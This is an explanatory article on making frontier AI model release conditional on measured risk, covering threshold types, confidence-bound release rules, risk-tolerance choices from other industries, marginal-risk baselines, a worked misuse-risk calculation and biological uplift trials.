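# Measured-risk thresholds as conditions for releasing frontier AI models

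## What does it mean to make release depend on measured risk?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or beats the most capable models of its time. Developers have mostly relied on their own judgement to decide whether to release such a model for use outside the company. A measured-risk threshold would replace part of that judgement with a test result. The developer would set a risk limit in advance, test the model, and release it only if the tests showed, with a stated level of statistical confidence, that its risk was below the limit.

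A developer can release a model in several ways. Usually it keeps the model on its own machines and sells access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. It can also limit API access to selected users. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, for anyone to download. A company that runs the model itself can tighten a filter or block an abuser after release, but it can't do either on copies that other people have downloaded.

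In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply their estimates of harm by a factor that reflects this difference. They set exposure under a public API at 1, with a lower value for restricted access and a higher one for open weights, because people who download a model can remove its safety layers and retrain it. The researchers assumed these values and admit that their evidence is weakest on this point. Cybersecurity provides a separate reason to release a model only to selected users, because the same skills help people fix vulnerabilities and exploit them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study, compared giving a new model to everyone with giving it to defenders first while attackers stay one generation behind. Giving defenders the head start was the better choice in 80% to 95% of the study's random draws, depending on which model replaced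 which. The release decision is therefore rarely a simple yes or no, and a model that fails a condition for open weights might still pass one for vetted users.

Companies also use their newest models internally, often before anyone else has them. A condition on release does not restrict this internal use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know little about how companies decide on it.

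### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), each company promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised to deploy a model only if it judged that the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards working) would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model.

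This was when the industry, as a group, committed to saying how much risk would be too much. The text lets a company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment. Outsiders or insiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text does not require a number or a confidence level. The UK government reported that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds, a slightly more ambitious goal but not a more detailed one.

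The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer assesses severe risks and makes decisions about development and release. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. They note that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn parts of it into law.

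### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

In those frameworks, "threshold" can mean several things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) provides the standard way of sorting them, which is by the quantity each threshold limits.

A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A regulator can check this number easily, and a developer can forecast it before training begins, but it is a poor indicator of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, observes that better algorithms may let developers build a high-risk model with less computation than once thought necessary, while a rule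 based on size may leave evaluators with too many large, harmless models to assess. Koessler and her co-authors would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to identify models that need closer examination.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for new safeguards. The Forum's example is the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Evaluators can test for this fairly directly, which is largely why capability thresholds have become the most common kind. But harm also depends on how many people would want to misuse the ability, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared, and a capability test doesn't measure these. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was,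 which can make thresholds too strict or too loose. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues described much the same practice and added that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete accident.

A risk threshold limits harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, a risk threshold might require that a system not raise the probability of criminals using it to cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. This is the quantity decision-makers care about, and it lets them compare different dangers. Cyber and biological risks can both be measured in expected deaths, for example, while capability scores in the two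 areas have no common unit.

Risk is hard to estimate because there have been few past incidents, so estimates rely on modelling and expert opinion. Knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and governments know more about who might attack. The 2024 paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. It recommends that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

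That is a real objection to a strict release rule, raised by the people who worked out the concept, and it still applies. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that the field still has no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. However, there is also an argument for such a rule in the same 2024 paper. Companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the estimated risk is acceptable, and a limit fixed in advance takes that option away. A fixed limit also gives them a reason to report a lower estimate, so the rule depends on somebody checking the measurement.

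### What a test can measure

"Measured" can also mean several things. Suppose the worry is that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator could test whether the model can write working instructions, how often it does so when a user asks, or how often skilled attackers can get the instructions out of the finished product with its filters in place. These three tests can give very different results for the same model.

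Measurements of risk can concern a model's capabilities or its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensity is how the model tends to behave. For example, a model may know how to instruct a weapon-maker and still refrain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that a dangerous capability shows harm is possible, but judging how likely the harm is requires knowing the system's propensity to use that capability. It also warns that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

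Evaluators can measure a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about). Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. None of the four is dangerous in itself, so the result is weaker evidence that evaluators can measure dangerous propensities. In practice, risk assessments test even fewer propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a programming model, covers capabilities and propensities separately, but its propensities section contains only one assessment, of honesty, which the report describes as an initial step.

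The third test is how well safeguards (the refusals, filters and access limits meant to reduce harm) hold up against people trying to get past them. The European AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, calls for safeguards to be robust under adversarial pressure and names two forms of it: jailbreaking (wording requests to get past the model's refusals) and fine-tuning (training the model further so that it stops refusing).

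The distinction matters because a low rate of harmful behaviour can have different causes, and each can fail for a different reason. A model that lacked an ability may gain it when someone supplies better tools. A model that usually refuses harmful requests may comply when given an unusual prompt. A filter works until an attacker finds a gap in it, and may then fail against anyone who reads about the method.

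### The rule

Let p be the behaviour rate, the share of trials in which the system does or enables one specified harmful thing. Let L be the highest rate that the developer, or a regulator, has agreed beforehand to accept. Testing never reveals p exactly, because evaluators see only a sample of all the requests that users might make. From that sample they compute U, the upper confidence bound, which is the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. The release condition is then:

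Release only if U < L, where U is the upper confidence bound on p for the system as deployed.

U is the upper end of a confidence interval, which is a range that evaluators compute from data. If they repeated the whole study many times with fresh trials, about 95 of every 100 ranges produced by a 95% method would contain the true rate. The 95% describes the method, but people often misread it as the chance that the true rate lies in the particular range at hand.

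The release rule uses only the upper bound, so evaluators can choose a method whose upper bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of repetitions. A system whose true rate is at or above the limit would then pass a single round of testing at most 5% of the time.

Suppose a developer may release a model only if the upper confidence bound on its rate of harmful results is below 2%. One developer runs 100 trials and sees one harmful result, while another runs 1,000 and sees ten. Both observe a rate of 1%, but with a standard method at 95% confidence, the first developer's upper bound is about 4.7% and the second's is about 1.7%, so only the second may release. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and running fewer trials makes that burden harder to meet.

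In the rule, "only if" makes the condition necessary but leaves open whether it is sufficient, so a company may meet it and still hold the model back for some other reason. "As deployed" means that evaluators test the system users will get, including its tools, instructions and filters. Downloadable weights have no such fixed system because any user can remove the filters, so the sensible reading of p in that case is the rate without the removable safeguards.

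Estimating risk from a behaviour rate also requires an argument about how many people will try to elicit the behaviour and how much damage follows when the model helps them. The rule is therefore still open to the objection that AI risk is hard to estimate. Much of that difficulty is confined to the choice of L, and the other side of the inequality is something evaluators can count.

### How much of the rule exists

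The full rule, which is a proposal, has five parts: a limit, a measured quantity, a treatment of uncertainty, a measured safeguard effect and published evidence. Existing policies adopt some of these parts, with varying strictness.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, probably came closest to setting a limit on a measured rate. Its criterion for deployment, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), was that a system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The quoted criterion includes a p and an L but no U. A model that answered 4 of 100 such queries would meet it, although a true rate of nearly 9% would still be compatible with that result at 95% confidence. Numerical limits can also be lenient; the same policy accepted any dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK.

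Uncertainty gets more attention in Europe. Companies that sign the AI Office's Code agree to proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, and to include a safety margin in that judgment. The margin must account for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, improvements made after the assessment, and attackers getting around safeguards. It is broader than a confidence bound, which covers only sampling error, but also vaguer, because the Code lets a company express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often leave the margin out.

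The Code comes closer to the full rule on safeguards and evidence. Signatories report to the AI Office how the model's risk with safeguards in place compares with its risk when evaluators have drawn out its full ability. They also submit all relevant test results, explain how they scored them, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Most of this goes to the regulator, and the public gets summaries where they are necessary under the Code.

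The Code requires companies to define measurable tiers of risk, chiefly in terms of capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that fixing these tiers early stops providers from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. But providers still choose the level of risk they will accept. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to this, arguing that the risks fall on everyone. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, as independent bodies do for food and medicines.

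## How is the limit on acceptable risk chosen?

The limit L in the release rule is a rate of bad test results. A developer picks 2% rather than 5%, for example, based on how much harm it believes a 2% rate would cause. Whoever sets L therefore has to decide first how much harm is acceptable, and then use a model of how test results turn into harm to work out the rate.

### Severity and yearly probability

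A limit on harm consists of two numbers, a severity and the highest yearly probability that people will accept for harm at least that severe. One such limit is a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer this form in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI. For harms that are hard to quantify, they accept a limit that describes the severity in words and puts a number only on the probability. Their example is a cap of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

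Whoever sets the limit also has to choose a unit for measuring severity. Raman, Madkour and colleagues point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, that people's appetite for risk may change considerably if severity is measured in quality of life instead of lives lost.

One pair covers accidents of one size. A cap on disasters that kill 1,000 people leaves open how often an accident may kill 50. Regulators can deal with this by setting several pairs and joining them into a curve. Engineers call it an F–N curve, because it gives the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Dutch planners long used this one as a guideline for hazardous industrial sites, for accidents with at least ten deaths:

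F = 0.001 / N² per year

Under this formula, an accident that kills ten or more people is allowed at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 or more once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 or more once in a billion years. Each tenfold rise in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. If the planners had cared only about the expected number of deaths, they would have needed to tighten it only tenfold, so they evidently thought one large disaster was worse than many small accidents that kill as many people in total.

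Such curves work poorly for AI at very high death tolls. Some of the harms that worry AI researchers could kill millions, and extending the Dutch line to a million deaths gives a limit of one accident in 10^15 years. No evidence about AI could show that a risk is that low. The 10% cap on infrastructure attacks is looser by many orders of magnitude, though it concerns a much smaller harm.

A limit also needs a stated scope. Raman and colleagues, following Koessler and colleagues, argue that a limit should be stricter when it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of harm. A 1% yearly limit, for instance, is equivalent to about 0.08% per month. Whether the limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry matters just as much. If ten companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is nearly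 10%.

### Figures from other industries

Koessler et al. and Ziosi et al. both cite limits from American aviation and British nuclear power. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out similar limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
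| UK nuclear power | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK workplaces | Death of a worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK industrial sites | Accident that kills 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 per year |
| Dutch industrial sites | Accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 2.5 million per year (from the curve above) |

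Campos and colleagues convert the aviation figure to one such failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. British regulators use two limits with a wide band between them. An operator whose risk falls inside the band must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be far out of proportion to the risk it removes.

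The HSE also sets the limit for the general public at 1 in 10,000 per year, ten times stricter than for workers, because the public has the risk imposed on it by others. The same would be true of most potential victims of an AI-assisted attack.

The last two rows differ by a factor of 500. They aren't quite equivalent, since the British number is the limit beyond which a risk is intolerable, while the Dutch one was a guideline that local authorities could depart from if they gave reasons. Even so, two neighbouring countries with much the same engineering knowledge chose very different numbers for the same kind of accident.

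AI companies could adopt one of these limits, but they would struggle to show that they met it. AI developers change their models often, and customers use them in ways that nobody listed beforehand, whereas an aircraft type keeps roughly the same design for years and its makers know what it is for. Nuclear engineers often estimate risk from records of how frequently components have failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes AI risk estimates as mostly qualitative, and says any numbers usually come from experts. The Forum adds that AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse than the aviation industry does. Past failures are a weaker guide to risk when attackers are looking for new ones.

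Aviation also has a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, that decides how often a catastrophic failure may occur, and every aircraft maker has to meet that limit. No AI regulator has set a comparable limit.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A limit can apply to all the risk in some area or only to the risk that a new model adds. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these absolute and marginal risk. They consider marginal risk generally sensible to measure. A release decision can change only marginal risk, which is also easier to estimate because evaluators can compare two situations without knowing the true probability of a rare catastrophe in either.

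*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to compare the risk of an attack with and without a language model. It breaks the attack into steps, uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate each step for attackers who have no model, and then estimates how much a model adds. This works less well for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios have no baseline without AI.

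Koessler and colleagues also favour basing the limit on marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided that the increase is measured in absolute units. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The first difficulty is choosing a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes a static baseline, fixed at some date such as 2023, from one that changes as other models become available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly distinguishes a world without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already released. Its review found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they referred to.

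Suppose a rule lets a model add up to one percentage point to the yearly probability of some disaster. Ten developers release models in turn, and each model adds 0.9 points to the existing risk. With a moving baseline, which includes the risk added by earlier releases, all ten pass and the yearly risk rises by nine points. With a fixed baseline, the second release fails because the first two together add 1.8 points. The Forum calls this upward drift "risk creep".

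According to Williams and colleagues, by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework of February 2025 put a model in its "critical" class only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Under a literal reading, neither of two equally dangerous models would be classed as critical, because the scenario could occur with the other.

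One argument for companies comparing themselves with rivals is that strict filters on one company's model may protect nobody if a rival's model already helps people build biological weapons and has weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues think this holds only if the attacker knows about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gains no advantage from using both models together. They think these conditions often fail. The argument doesn't apply to accidents, because a model that gives bad health advice harms its own users regardless of how many people a rival's model harms.

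When total risk is high, each developer's marginal risk can be small. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's share of the risk must be a large fraction of the total. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI built has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of catastrophe is then about 89%, compared with about 86% for two developers, so the third adds only about three percentage points.

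The post's writer conceded the point, but the example seems to show what is wrong with a marginal test. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would lower the risk by less than three percentage points, even though the risk would disappear if all three withdrew. Courts have met similar reasoning. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to cause the disease. Each owner can claim to have made no difference, but some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

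European transport regulation has a marginal test, known by its French initials GAMAB, that requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This test is less prone to drift because it permits no increase in risk and because new transport equipment often replaces the old. A new AI model, however, usually joins those already available, and nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

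It is probably better to measure marginal risk from a fixed date and count all the risk AI has added since then against one limit. The Forum objects that a static baseline ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI, but evaluators could correct for those. It also objects that such a baseline could handicap a careful developer whose competitors release models with weaker safeguards. This is a real drawback, because a competitor could use up the whole limit, and the careful developer would then have to hold back a model that added very little risk. One developer can't solve this problem alone, whatever limit it adopts.

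### From a tolerance to something testable

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and Campos and colleagues describe a method for doing so. Their method starts with a risk tolerance, expressed as a severity and a probability, and uses risk modelling to translate it into thresholds for two kinds of indicator that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator, usually a capability score, tracks danger. A key control indicator tracks how well safeguards work, for example through the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. Once a model reaches the threshold for the risk indicator, the developer must meet the matching control threshold or pause development.

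Any two of the three quantities determine the third. With a fixed tolerance, a more capable model needs better safeguards, and if the safeguards can't improve, capability has to stay lower. In the framework's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, would need a specified level of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The L of the release rule is a control threshold in this scheme, which limits how often the protected system still does the harmful thing.

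Expert judgement links the risk tolerance to a test score. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts might say, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Campos and colleagues admit that such links are still hard to establish, so even a precise tolerance can lead to a rather speculative test score.

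They also treat the tolerance as a budget. A company that uses more of it on the cyber risk that comes with better coding ability has less left for other dangers. This would stop risks from accumulating within one company, but not across several.

Raman and colleagues begin with outcomes that society should never accept and place thresholds well short of them. They would act when a model brings a "substantial" increase in risk, before the risk reaches a "severe" level. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert. They think some thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, because users can get past nearly all safeguards by jailbreaking or retraining the model.

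The paper's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a model substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. "Substantially" here means only that the increase is more than detectable. The paper argues against counting every statistically significant increase as intolerable, because a large enough study can detect a tiny effect and developers would then have a reason to run insensitive tests. It gives a method for setting limits but leaves the numbers to others, and its sample thresholds for misinformation and automated AI research use "x%" and "y%" as placeholders.

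### Who should choose it?

These methods cannot determine whether a 1% yearly chance of disaster is too high. That is a political question, because the answer depends on how much people value safety, who would suffer and what they would get in return. Newman and colleagues' objection to companies answering it alone has wide support. Campos and colleagues say that regulators should set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Because the respondents were experts, the survey is better evidence of distrust of self-regulation than of what the public would accept.

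Companies have knowledge that governments lack, but they need it to estimate the risk. Deciding whether to accept that risk is a separate task. Raman and colleagues would therefore have governments decide how much harm is acceptable and developers demonstrate that their models stay within that limit.

The companies' best reply is that governments haven't done their part. The countries that agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds meant to have them ready before the next summit, in February 2025. In April 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to define acceptable risk in terms of harm as an open problem in the field. Meanwhile, companies cannot avoid choosing a limit. Campos and colleagues observe that a developer that picks its safeguards has already accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't tell what that level is. They propose that developers state the level openly, consult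 the public and regulators, and justify any departure from the norms of other industries.

At least one company fell short of this modest request in late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the company 0% for its process of defining a risk tolerance, having found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept, or had compared its approach with other industries' norms.

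A national regulator would have more legitimacy than a company, but it wouldn't represent everyone at risk either. Raman and colleagues note that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic elsewhere. A government that hosts AI companies also has reasons to be lenient. Even so, its limit would apply equally to competitors, which no company's own limit can do.

### Can benefits offset risk?

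A model that helps find new drugs may save many lives, so refusing to release it can also do harm. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the same biological skills can speed up drug discovery and lower the barriers to building a weapon. It leaves the trade-off to public debate. Raman and colleagues argue that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk, but that below that level regulators should give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. They expect the balance to differ by field, because defenders can often patch software fairly quickly, while physical defences against a biological attack take longer and cost more.

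Ziosi and colleagues are wary of cost–benefit analysis, the usual tool for such comparisons, because it works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price. They also describe an older principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk may be acceptable if the same project removes as much risk elsewhere. For AI, this would mean comparing, for example, the cyberattacks it prevents to the biological attacks it enables, and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

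Still, a limit that gave no weight to benefits would be hard to defend. The only way to eliminate aviation accidents is to stop flying, so setting any limit above zero means accepting that flying is worth some risk. British safety regulators rule out activities whose risk is above an upper limit, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Below that limit, they let people run risks for the sake of the benefits as long as operators keep reducing the risks. Under its 2025 framework, Meta similarly considered benefits when deciding how to release models below its critical threshold.

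Whoever sets the limit should also decide in advance how much extra risk to allow in return for a model's benefits. Otherwise, a developer whose model exceeded the limit could justify releasing it by raising its forecast of those benefits. The people who would bear the risk may also receive little of the benefit. For example, a regulator that wants to credit medical models for the lives they might save could set a looser limit for them before testing starts, and their developers would then have to meet that limit.

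## How does a test result become an estimate of harm?

A safety test measures things like how often an AI model answers a dangerous request, and a risk model is the calculation that turns such results into an estimate of harm. For deliberate misuse, the calculation usually multiplies four factors: how many people try to cause the harm, what share of them get working help from the AI, how much the help improves their chances, and how much damage each successful attempt does. Safety tests can supply the share who get help. The other factors come from crime statistics, experiments on people and expert judgement, and are usually much less certain.

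### A worked example

An estimate of harm starts with a threat scenario, a specific account of who attacks what, and how. As an example with invented numbers, suppose criminal groups make 1,000 serious attempts a year to shut down hospital computer systems, and an attempt counts as successful if it does at least $10 million in damage. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, so hospitals suffer about ten successful attacks a year.

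A developer then releases a new model. Despite its safeguards, attackers get working help from it in 2% of their attempts, and this help raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. Twenty attempts a year now have help. On average 0.2 of those twenty would have succeeded anyway, and 0.6 succeed with the help, so the release adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. As a formula:

added attacks per year = N × h × (s₁ − s₀)

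N is the number of attempts, h is the share that get help, s₀ is the chance of success without help, and s₁ is the chance of success with it. Multiplying by the damage per attack gives at least $4 million a year in extra harm.

Suppose the regulator has decided to allow at most 0.1 added attacks a year, which is roughly a 10% yearly chance of at least one. The formula then gives the highest acceptable value of h:

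h ≤ 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.02) = 0.5%

This 0.5% is the value of L in the release rule. The model in the example exceeds it by a factor of four, so the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model.

This limit is easy to misapply because h is a share of attempts, while many tests measure a share of requests. An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the question. If each attacker makes ten requests, and each request independently has a 0.5% chance of getting help, nearly 5% of attackers will get it. Keeping the share of attackers who get help at 0.5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per request. Real requests aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a jailbreak can reuse it and pass it on. Designing each trial to imitate an attacker's whole effort is safer.

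The formula also treats N, the number of attempts, as fixed, although an AI model that makes attacks easier may attract new attackers. If the release raised the number of attempts by 10%, to 1,100, the extra hundred would add about one successful attack a year, even if none of them got past the safeguards when doing so would have affected the outcome. That is more than twice the harm in the original calculation.

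### How the uncertainty adds up

Suppose analysts are 90% sure that each of the three factors (N, h and the gain s₁ − s₀) lies within a factor of three of their best guess. If all three guesses were too low by that much, the true figure would be 27 times higher, or about 11 added attacks a year. If the errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel out. If they also follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the 90% range for the product runs from about 0.06 to 2.7 attacks a year. The limit of 0.1 is near the bottom of that range.

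The average of this distribution is about 0.8, twice the 0.4 from multiplying the best guesses. It is higher because an error that triples the harm raises the average more than an error that cuts the harm to a third lowers it. A developer that reported only the product of its best guesses would understate the expected harm by half.

More testing narrows only the uncertainty about h. Even if evaluators knew h exactly, the range would run from about 0.08 to 1.9. To be 95% sure of staying below 0.1 added attacks, the regulator would need to lower L from 0.5% to about 0.1%. Supporting even 0.5% takes about 600 trials without a failure. A developer that found this too strict would do better to study attackers than to run more tests of the same kind.

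### Uplift trials

Researchers can measure the gain from s₀ to s₁, a form of uplift, by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with or without an AI model and comparing the results. Such trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers and listed only Anthropic as having reported one.

Anthropic describes its trials in system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Control groups had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave PhD-level experts four days to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus.

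| Model | Participants | Control score | Score with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Outside contractors | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Contractors, groups of 8–10 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Contractors, groups of 8–10 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
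| Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | about 34% (implied by the ratio) | 67% | 1.97 |

For the weapon-planning trials, Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's measured uplift was below 2.8, but the groups were small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for its ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.7. Opus 4 would therefore have failed a rule requiring the upper bound to be no more than 2.8. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by judgement, considering the result too close to rule out the higher risk category, and released the model with stricter safeguards.

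Opus 4.5 came even closer to its threshold. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, would be an important signal of rising capability. The results were 1.97 and 5.8. The gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the sampling error of a small trial. Anthropic had chosen cautious thresholds, though, since a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model averaged 4.3 critical failures in a virology trial, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. If the scoring stayed the same, Mythos Preview crossed the 2025 threshold of 4.5.

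These scores don't measure a plan's chance of success. Every participant in the Claude 4 trial made critical errors, so a plan that scored 63% might have had no better chance of working than one that scored 25%. No model could have reached the fivefold level on this test, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. Anthropic says it isn't sure how uplift on a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model.

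A laboratory trial comes closer to measuring s₀ and s₁. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people and basic protocols, and found no sign of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the pilot as weak evidence either way and says the company was helping to fund a larger study.

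### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on that larger scale, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

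The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so.

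This difference was not statistically significant. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size if the AI had no effect, but the result doesn't show that it had none. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the data were compatible with AI access cutting success to about 1.6% or raising it to about 17%. The ratios from Anthropic's planning trials all lie inside this interval, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

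The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Yet in the invented hospital example, help that doubled the chance of success would add 0.2 attacks a year, twice the limit.

A developer could easily describe such a result as "no significant uplift" and treat it as a pass. The release rule prevents this by using the upper bound. If the rule instead depended on whether the trial found a significant effect, a developer could pass most easily by recruiting very few people.

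Other results in the study suggest that the AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Its largest advantage was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. This makes a modest benefit more likely than none, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

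The participants were imperfect stand-ins for attackers. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, but would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps, none of which the trial required. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

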